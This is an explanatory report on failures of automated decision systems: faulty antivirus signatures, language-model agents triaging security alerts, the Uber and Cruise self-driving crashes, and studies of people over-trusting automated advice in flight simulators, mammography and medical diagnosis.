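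The last check is a limit on how many computers the software may act on before a person approves more. With a limit of 50, the company with 10,000 computers would have lost 50 of them to the faulty signature. If a real worm had infected 5,000, the same limit would have left 4,950 untreated until somebody responded. The limit should therefore depend on the action. It may be acceptable for the software to block a suspicious network address on every computer, but not to delete a system file on all of them. A sudden rise in detections just after an update is also evidence of a faulty signature, although a fast outbreak can look similar.

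### A similar error in 2026

On 30 April 2026, an update to Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, made it identify two genuine DigiCert *root certificates* as malware. Windows uses root certificates to verify that websites and signed programs are authentic. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) reports that Defender rated the threat as severe and quarantined the certificates. *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware* (2026), a notice from Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team, warns that this could disrupt secure connections and the verification of signed software.

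Microsoft acknowledged the false alarms but did not explain them. Researchers suspected a link with a recent theft at DigiCert, in which attackers obtained codes for 60 code-signing certificates and used some of the certificates to sign malware. The two root certificates were not part of that theft. Like McAfee's signature, the Defender update may have responded to a real threat but matched something legitimate related to it. The repair was much easier this time because a later Defender update restored the certificates, so nobody had to visit each computer.

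### AI agents that close security alerts

Automated systems can also respond to an alert by closing it. In a company's security operations centre, analysts first *triage* alerts, deciding which to close and which to investigate. Wrongly closing an alert lets an attack continue, without any computer crashes to reveal the mistake.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested language-model agents on this task. They replayed four days of recorded logs containing a multi-stage attack and tested the agents on a sample of 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them from the attack. An agent started from one alert, searched the surrounding logs with a fixed set of tools, and either dismissed the alert or escalated it to an analyst. The researchers compared five common designs with their own, AIDA, and ran all six on GPT-4.1, a model from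 April 2025. The counts below follow from their published results:

| Design | Attacks dismissed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|
| A few searches, then a decision | 91 (40.4%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Step-by-step searching | 116 (51.6%) | 15 (1.5%) |
| Majority vote of three investigations | 122 (54.2%) | 3 (0.3%) |
| Review of its own decision | 115 (51.1%) | 65 (6.4%) |
| Answering its own checking questions | 158 (70.2%) | 69 (6.8%) |
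| AIDA | 7 (3.1%) | 12 (1.2%) |

The five common designs often treated an empty search as a sign of safety. The step-by-step agent dismissed 98.6% of attacks when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. Across the five designs, agents closed 1,148 alerts without finding any records, and 211 of these (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of all alerts, so closing an alert after finding nothing was no more reliable than closing one at random.

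Asking an agent to check its own decisions increased its errors. The self-reviewing agent changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. The agent with checking questions corrected 25 and introduced 132. Both reviewers could see the original reasoning, and the self-reviewing agent made most of its changes without finding any new record. Comparing different designs also gave less protection than their separate error rates suggest. All five missed the same 26 attacks, compared with about nine if their misses had been independent. They shared a model and a set of tools, and some attacks were probably harder for any agent to recognise.

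In AIDA, one agent gathers evidence and proposes a decision, a second challenges the proposal without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA can dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity is harmless or has done a sufficiently complete search, and it treats an empty result as a gap in the evidence. It made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs.

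The drop in missed attacks seems to come mainly from how the first agent gathers and interprets evidence. The debate between agents does not explain it. The deciding agent overturned 31 proposals, all correctly, but in every case the first agent had wanted to escalate a harmless alert. In a smaller trial with 54 attacks, the first agent alone caught as many attacks as the full system while processing less than a fifth as much text.

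The 3.1% also may not hold elsewhere. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so a program that escalated every alert from those two rules would have beaten AIDA in both columns of the table. AIDA caught only one of the five attacks of rarer kinds. In a second scenario with different attacks, it caught 19 of 20 with two false escalations, but this is a small sample from the same family of datasets. Attacks are also far rarer in most real alert queues. If 0.1% of alerts were attacks and AIDA's error rates stayed the same, only about 8% of its escalations would be real attacks.

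The choice of model can matter as much as the design. With AIDA's design, the open model Gemma4 31B caught every attack in the smaller trial, but more than a third of its escalations were false. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) found a similar bias in GPT-4o-mini, which recognised only 14 of 30 false alerts in one dataset, while GPT-5 recognised all 30. GPT-5 also caught four of the five real attacks in that dataset, but five attacks are too few to estimate how often it would miss one.

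A company that lets an agent close alerts can measure how many attacks it misses by having analysts re-examine a random sample of the closed alerts. Among 100 alerts closed by the agent with checking questions, analysts would find about 14 attacks. With AIDA, they would have only an even chance of finding any, so confirming a low miss rate takes a much larger sample.

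## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, and the Cruise collision of 2023

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber was testing its driving software in the car, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The software gave the woman several labels within a few seconds, whereas the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado and McAfee's software each acted on a single wrong label. Each time the label changed, Uber's software discarded its record of how she had been moving.

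The main account of the Uber crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car's radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. At 44 mph, the car had enough time to stop.

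### From a label to a predicted path

Uber's software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. According to the NTSB's technical supplement, *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software then predicted the object's path from its *tracking history*, the series of places where the sensors had already detected it, and from a goal that depended on its label. For example, the software usually gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

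When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and treated the object as new. This may be reasonable, because a new label could mean that the sensors have picked up a different object. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from the person's observed speed that they would cross, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

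### The last 5.6 seconds

Investigators reconstructed the labels and predictions from the car's recorded data:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
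| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

From 5.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted that the woman was standing still each time it changed her label, except the last. When a label lasted a little longer, the software had a short tracking history again, which it combined with the goal for that label to predict that she was travelling along the left lane in the same direction as the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her to the right, but 0.3 seconds later it could no longer do so. It never predicted that she would walk across the road.

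Better labels alone would not have fixed this. "Bicycle" was partly right, since the woman was pushing one, but it led the system to predict that she would ride along the lane. Even "pedestrian" would have helped only if the label had lasted, because she was not near a crosswalk.

Her positions alone, without any label, would have given a better forecast, assuming only that someone walking across a road will keep walking. At 5.6 seconds she was about 10 feet from the edge of the median. By 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left lane, which the road's dimensions place about 20 feet from the median. She had therefore walked about 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or roughly 6 feet per second. At that pace she would cross the 13.6-foot lane in about 2.3 seconds and enter the car's lane 1.6 seconds before the car reached her. The lidar detected her partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds.

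### Action suppression

Uber's software normally changed speed gently. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of gravitational acceleration, or braking so abruptly that the deceleration changed by more than 5 metres per second squared each second.

In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second, a delay called *action suppression*. During that second it checked the hazard again and looked for another path, and the operator could take control. If the danger remained, the software braked up to its limits only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

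In Tempe, action suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car traveled about 60 feet during the suppression. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. This worry was reasonable, since a car that often brakes hard for nothing is likely to be hit from behind more often. Uber's self-driving cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. The investigators do not report how many of these 25 followed needless braking.

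The delay applied only in emergencies, when there was least time to spare. A one-second pause does little harm if a collision is five seconds away, but uses up most of the remaining time if the collision is 1.2 seconds away. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression could be reasonable in a system still in development. It objected to combining the delay with a rule against braking merely to make a crash less severe, because together they left the operator as the only protection.

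The software also gave the operator no alert when the suppression began, even though she was supposed to take over during that second. A needless beep does far less harm than a needless emergency stop, so the alert should have a much lower threshold. Uber's software instead sounded it only after determining that the car could not brake in time.

Removing the delay would not have saved the woman by itself. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, assuming that the brakes respond instantly, gives these results for different ways of braking:

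| Braking | Result |
|---|---|
| What happened | Impact at 39 mph |
| From 1.2 seconds, within Uber's limits | Impact at about 35 mph |
| From 1.2 seconds, with four times the limit on abruptness | Impact at about 23 mph |
| From 2.5 seconds, within Uber's limits | Car stops about 20 feet short |

The limit on how abruptly the car could brake was meant for ordinary driving, and in an emergency it mattered more than the delay. These precautions against false alarms prevented an effective response. If the software had correctly predicted the crossing a little over a second earlier, the car could have made an ordinary stop instead of needing emergency braking.

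### The operator and the disabled Volvo brakes

The operator was watching a television show on her phone. Video from inside the car shows that while it was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time.

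The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

The operator deserves some of the blame, but Uber had good reason to expect inattention. People are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and this operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phone use. Its cameras could have revealed more cases, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. In autumn 2017, the company also replaced its two-person crews with single operators, which allowed it to run more cars.

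The software's difficulty with jaywalkers was also foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained its operators for such encounters, but its software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

The Volvo's built-in system for detecting pedestrians and braking automatically was another possible safeguard, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

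Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the simulation, the automatic brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Unlike Uber's software, Volvo's system then braked hard. When the car missed her, slowing down had given her time to walk clear.

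The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the situation on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Volvo's system used its own sensors and software, so it would not have repeated Uber's labelling errors. This made it a useful second detector, unlike the Patriot crew's IFF check, whose result the battery's computer had already used.

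### Uber's changes after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Its software now kept an object's tracking history when the label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and quadrupled the limit on how abruptly the car could brake. It moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on. It also went back to two people per car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

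Uber ran a simulation in which a newer version of its software processed the sensor data from the crash. The new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and started to brake more than four seconds before the impact. This shows that the original sensors had collected enough information. It does not show how much the retained tracking history contributed, because the new version also classified her correctly. Uber ran the simulation itself and knew which crash the software had to avoid.

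Uber also reported that removing action suppression had not increased unnecessary hard braking. This is encouraging, but Uber tested the change on a short loop at 25 mph, which is much easier than driving on the 45 mph roads it had designed the delay for.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian at a junction in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her at about 18.6 mph and stopped, then drove forward about 20 feet with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that she suffered serious injuries but survived.

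Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with parts of Exponent's analysis blacked out. Exponent concluded that the first impact was probably unavoidable. The taxi would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, about when the woman landed in its lane. A human driver would probably have hit her too.

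The more important error came after the impact. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that one part of the software detects collisions and chooses the car's response based on what the car hit, where the impact was on the car, and how severe it seems. In many cases the car pulls over out of traffic, and in others it stays where it is. The taxi had driven into a person on the ground in front of it, but the software classified this as a side collision and commanded the car to pull over.

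Exponent traced the wrong classification partly to the software's inaccurate tracking of the woman's position, both at the moment of impact and while she was under the car. A separate error made things worse. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over should end, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot where the taxi had stopped and looked for another.

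The software had labelled the woman as a pedestrian only intermittently, but Exponent ruled this out as a factor in the failure because the software's post-collision rules treated everything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. Cruise's designers had protected this part of the system against one kind of wrong label, but the system still depended on knowing where the person was and on correctly classifying the impact.

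The sensors briefly detected the woman's legs while she was under the taxi, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. A simple check that did not depend on the collision label ended the dragging, although far too late. It detected that the left rear wheel was rotating differently from the other wheels and triggered an immediate stop 5.8 seconds after the first contact. The taxi came to rest three seconds later. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have been aware of an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

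This account depends heavily on investigations that Cruise paid for. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman's (2024) safety-engineering paper on the crash drew mostly on the same two reports, so it is not a separate source for the facts. Still, Exponent's main finding was unfavourable to its client, and Cruise had already admitted the misclassification in its recall notice.

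California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The state said one reason was that the company had not disclosed the dragging when it met officials the morning after the collision. Cruise's chief executive later resigned and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

The recall covered 950 copies of the software. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between 5% and 39%, so ordinary test driving would probably have missed the fault. Engineers would have had to look for it deliberately, for example by simulating collisions with people lying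 on the road. Cruise says that its corrected software would have kept the taxi stationary on 2 October.

### Planning when the label is uncertain

Uber's decision to keep the tracking history is the most direct remedy for the failure in Tempe. Software can predict that an object will keep moving in the same direction for the next two seconds without identifying it. But this works only if the track is accurate, which it was not in San Francisco. When a label changes because the software has mixed up two objects, the old history may also belong to the wrong object.

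A planner can allow for this by carrying several possibilities forward at once. Suppose that, four seconds before a possible impact, the software gives an object these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Possible label | Probability | Chance of crossing the car's path if the label is right | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Pedestrian | 10% | 20% | 2% |
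| Total | 100% | | 3% |

A planner that receives only the most likely label would treat the object as a vehicle and predict no crossing. A planner that keeps all three labels and their probabilities would estimate a 3% chance of crossing. If slowing gently for no reason does 1 unit of harm, an unnecessary emergency stop does 50 and hitting a pedestrian does 1,000, the cost rule justifies slowing gently above a probability of about 0.1% and an emergency stop above about 5%. At 3%, the car should slow gently but not brake hard. It would then be moving more slowly if the object turned out to be a pedestrian, and it would avoid the hard braking for false alarms that worried Uber.

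This approach is hard to apply on a busy street, where many objects have a small chance of crossing. If the software overestimates those chances, the car will drive too slowly and annoy or endanger the drivers behind it. The small probabilities therefore have to be well calibrated, which requires a great deal of data on rare behaviour. But Uber's software could have done better in Tempe without fine calibration. Its classification switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" within about a second, and the planner could have been designed to slow the car in response to such instability.

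A car's fallback, what it does when it can't be sure, also matters. Uber's car assumed that an unknown object would not move, which is a safe assumption about a cardboard box but not about a person. After a collision, Cruise's car could stay still or pull over. If blocking a lane needlessly does 1 unit of harm and dragging a person does 1,000, the car should pull over only when the chance that someone is underneath or touching it is below about 0.1%, so a "side collision" label would have to be extremely reliable to justify moving.

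Waiting was harmful in Tempe because Uber's car was moving at 43 mph and lost distance it needed for braking. It would have helped in San Francisco, where Cruise's car had already stopped and a pause would have done little more than block a lane. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible in the left side camera the whole time, so a person checking that camera could have seen that the taxi must not move.

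Staying still is not always safer, though. A car that stops on a railway crossing or in a fast lane at night may cause a second crash, so the harm from staying there can be much more than 1 unit. Designers would need to set the fallback according to the car's location, but one of the errors in San Francisco was in the car's map of its own lane.

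## People who follow wrong automated advice, in simulators and in mammography

The operator in Uber's test car and the crew of the Patriot battery each faced a single event, so nobody can be sure what they would have done without the automation. Experimenters can measure how an automated aid changes people's decisions by putting many people through the same events, some with the aid and some without. They started with simulated flights in the 1990s. Much of the later work concerns breast-cancer screening, where radiologists have had detection software since 1998.

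### Simulated flights

Skitka, working with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, gave 80 students a simplified flying task. Each student flew eight flights of just over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol over a moving target. They also had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

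| Average per student | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Missed events, of the six that the aid did not announce | 0.18 | 2.44 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | not applicable | 3.92 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 83.68 | 88.67 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

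On average, the aid still helped. Students who had it made about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the other 12, a net gain of five. Obeying it every time would have produced 88 correct responses, so these students did hardly better than the aid would have done alone. They could have settled every case by checking the instruments, which makes this a clearer example of over-reliance than most accidents in the field.

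The students thought that the aid's announcements and instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so too much faith in its accuracy doesn't explain the result. But those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Experienced professionals also follow wrong automated advice, so inexperience does not fully explain these errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights with automation failures. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of group, were more likely to check the automation and less likely to make errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Pilots also tended to "remember" warning signs that had never appeared, so their accounts are unreliable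 evidence of what they checked. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey also report that every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle.

Parasuraman and Manzey explain both kinds of error by competition for attention. A busy person whose aid is usually right has a reason to look at the instruments less often, and keeps doing so because nothing goes wrong most of the time. When the aid fails, the person isn't looking, or looks at the contrary evidence without taking it in. This fits their finding that complacency falls sharply when an aid's reliability varies over time, because the person then has a reason to keep checking. One of Skitka's results fits less well. If the students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target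 better with the aid, but there was no significant difference.

### Mammograms with wrong marks and ratings

Breast-cancer screening specialists examine mammograms (breast X-rays) of mostly healthy women and decide whom to recall for further tests. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

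| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging, that they did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI. The 60-point gap between inexperienced radiologists' accuracy with right and wrong suggestions therefore does not measure the harm done by the wrong ones. If they would have rated 50% of the cases correctly on their own, for example, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30.

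In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied *computer-aided detection* (CAD), an older kind of program that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. A British trial with 50 readers had found that CAD made no significant difference on average, but its cases included few cancers that the software had missed. The researchers therefore assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, of which the software had correctly marked only ten. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's marks, and 19 others saw them without.

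| Cases | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that CAD marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy women with false marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy women with no marks | 94% | 88% |

The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so some of the difference probably comes from the readers themselves. The group with CAD recalled fewer women in every row, even women whose cancers the software had marked correctly. But the gap was 9 percentage points for correctly marked cancers and 25 for unmarked ones, so the lack of marks probably also had an effect. Experienced readers later judged six of the cancers to be practically invisible on the X-rays. Excluding those six, readers with CAD recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with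 54% for readers without it.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a missing mark could lead a reader to stop searching too early, or to dismiss something ambiguous because the software had not marked it.

Both habits could have been reasonable in the earlier trial, in which all 20 readers with CAD had taken part. In that trial, at most a quarter of the unmarked cases were cancers, compared with a third in the new set. Nobody told the readers about the change, and four of the ten who returned a questionnaire thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, an unmarked mammogram is much stronger evidence that the patient does not have cancer than it was in either set.

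In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the UK's National Health Service judge the same 60 cases twice, first without a modern AI system and then, six weeks later, with it. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median *sensitivity*, the share of cancers they recalled, fell from 71% to 39%. For 14 healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged, their *specificity*, the share of healthy women they did not recall, rose from 21% to 39%.

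*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area. Eye tracking gives this some support, but the change was small, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second. Another problem is that the round with AI always came second, when half of the readers should have started with it. Both results mean that readers recalled fewer women in the second round, and they could look much the same if readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone.

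### How average results can improve while errors mislead

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed the British trial that had found no average effect. All 50 readers had judged the same 180 mammograms with and without CAD. The researchers scored each reader's skill without CAD as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect judgement scores 1. They measured a cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without CAD.

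With computer-aided detection (CAD), the 44 weaker readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six best readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones. That is about 32 more correct recall decisions by the weaker readers and 13 fewer by the best. The software had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the difficult ones.

The harm to the best readers is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 25.7 points, and the researchers chose the cutoffs between groups after looking at the data. They also identified the best readers by their scores without CAD. Some of those readers had probably been lucky and would have done worse on a second reading with or without the software. The researchers thought this effect was small because a reader's skill score was only weakly related to the share of cancers they found.

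A large trial can test whether such harm outweighs the benefit in real screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the software also marked suspicious findings for them. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In an earlier analysis of the trial, reported by ecancer, AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

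The trial's main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. ecancer describes this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The result supports the claim that AI was not substantially worse on this measure, but does not establish whether it was better.

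MASAI does not contradict the experiments with wrong marks. The table below reproduces the trial's overall sensitivity for 1,000 women with cancer, but the split between cancers that the AI marks and misses is invented:

| | AI marks the cancer | AI misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Found without AI | 702 | 36 | 738 |
| Found with AI | 787 | 18 | 805 |

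With AI, the readers in this example find half as many of the cancers that the AI misses, but 67 more cancers in total. If the rates in each column stayed the same, AI would do more harm than good once it missed more than about 34% of cancers. The software missed 67% of the cancers in Alberdi and colleagues' test set and 35% in Taib and colleagues'. Experimenters include so many errors because they need enough to study, but this makes their test sets unsuitable for estimating the average effect of AI in a clinic.

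The same change in behaviour may cause both the benefit and the harm. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists with AI detected cancer more accurately, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This is efficient if the tumour is in a marked area, but it makes a tumour elsewhere easier to miss. In MASAI, a falsely low risk score could also mean that no second radiologist read the mammogram. The trial's overall results include any harm from this, but they don't show how often it happened.

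### Doctors who consult a language model

Doctors now also ask language models for advice, and these models can give fluent reasoning for wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases, with optional access to ChatGPT's advice. For one group the advice was error-free, and for the other the researchers had inserted serious errors. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

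The course evidently did not fully protect the doctors from wrong advice. The trial can't show whether it helped, because all of them had taken it. Like Dratsch and colleagues, the researchers compared wrong advice with right advice, so part of the difference arises because the group given wrong advice missed the help that right advice provides.

Some of this may have little to do with automation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), which reports a related test on AI agents, cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians received wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy suffered regardless of the label. A mistaken colleague might therefore mislead a doctor as much as a faulty classifier would. But a classifier can repeat the same error in many hospitals at once,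 as McAfee's signature did on many computers.

### Ignoring alarms after many false ones

People can also learn to ignore an aid. Psychologists call responding to an alarm *compliance* and doing nothing while there is no alarm *reliance*. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) note in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* that false alarms and misses affect the two differently. Broadly, false alarms make people less willing to respond to an alarm, and misses make them less willing to rely on the absence of one.

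Readers who use CAD have to dismiss nearly all of its marks. Alberdi and colleagues cite an average of 2.06 marks per case for the software they studied. If five in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and the software marks each cancer twice, once in each of two X-ray views, then only ten of about 2,060 marks are true, or 0.5%. A reader who recalled every woman with a mark would overwhelm the clinic. Alberdi and colleagues point out that in these conditions the absence of marks may be more informative than their presence. The false alarms could therefore have encouraged the omission errors in their experiment.

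Hospitals call the same problem *alarm fatigue*. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) found that 89% of 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms from intensive care units were false. Staff who hear such alarms all day have good reason to respond slowly, but they will eventually ignore a real one.

Ignoring a share of alarms at random is a bad compromise. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If 25 of 100 alarms are true, and a needless response causes a loss of 1 unit and a missed emergency a loss of 10, responding to every alarm loses 75 units. Responding to a random 25 loses about 206, because the person ignores about 19 real emergencies. If a missed emergency causes a loss of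 only 2 units, ignoring every alarm loses 50 and responding to a random quarter loses about 56. Responding selectively makes sense only when people have other evidence about which alarms are true.

Parasuraman and Manzey cite an estimate that an aid stops being useful when its reliability drops below about 70%. They also cite studies in which people benefited from less reliable aids because they could see the raw data. The estimate is therefore a poor general rule, especially for detectors of rare events, whose alarms can be worth acting on even if most are false.

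### Tests of remedies

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several simple remedies on 144 students in crews, half of which had two members. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions, others learned that they must check them, and others learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

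Only the training about errors had a clear effect. Students who received it followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 after the order to check everything. The training did not reduce omission errors. This is plausible, since when the system misses an event, a person has no instruction to check and no cue to remember their training.

Adding a second crew member made no measurable difference. Crews missed an average of 31% of the unannounced events. If two people each missed 31% independently, a pair would miss only about 10%. But the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, and both crew members watched the same display with the same aid, so they were likely to miss the same events.

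Another approach is to make people think before they can see or accept advice, which researchers call *cognitive forcing*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 people. In one, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's. In another they had to wait for the advice, and in the third they saw it only if they asked. Overall, these designs reduced over-reliance more than showing the AI's advice with an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses an interface by user satisfaction may choose one that does less to prevent over-reliance.

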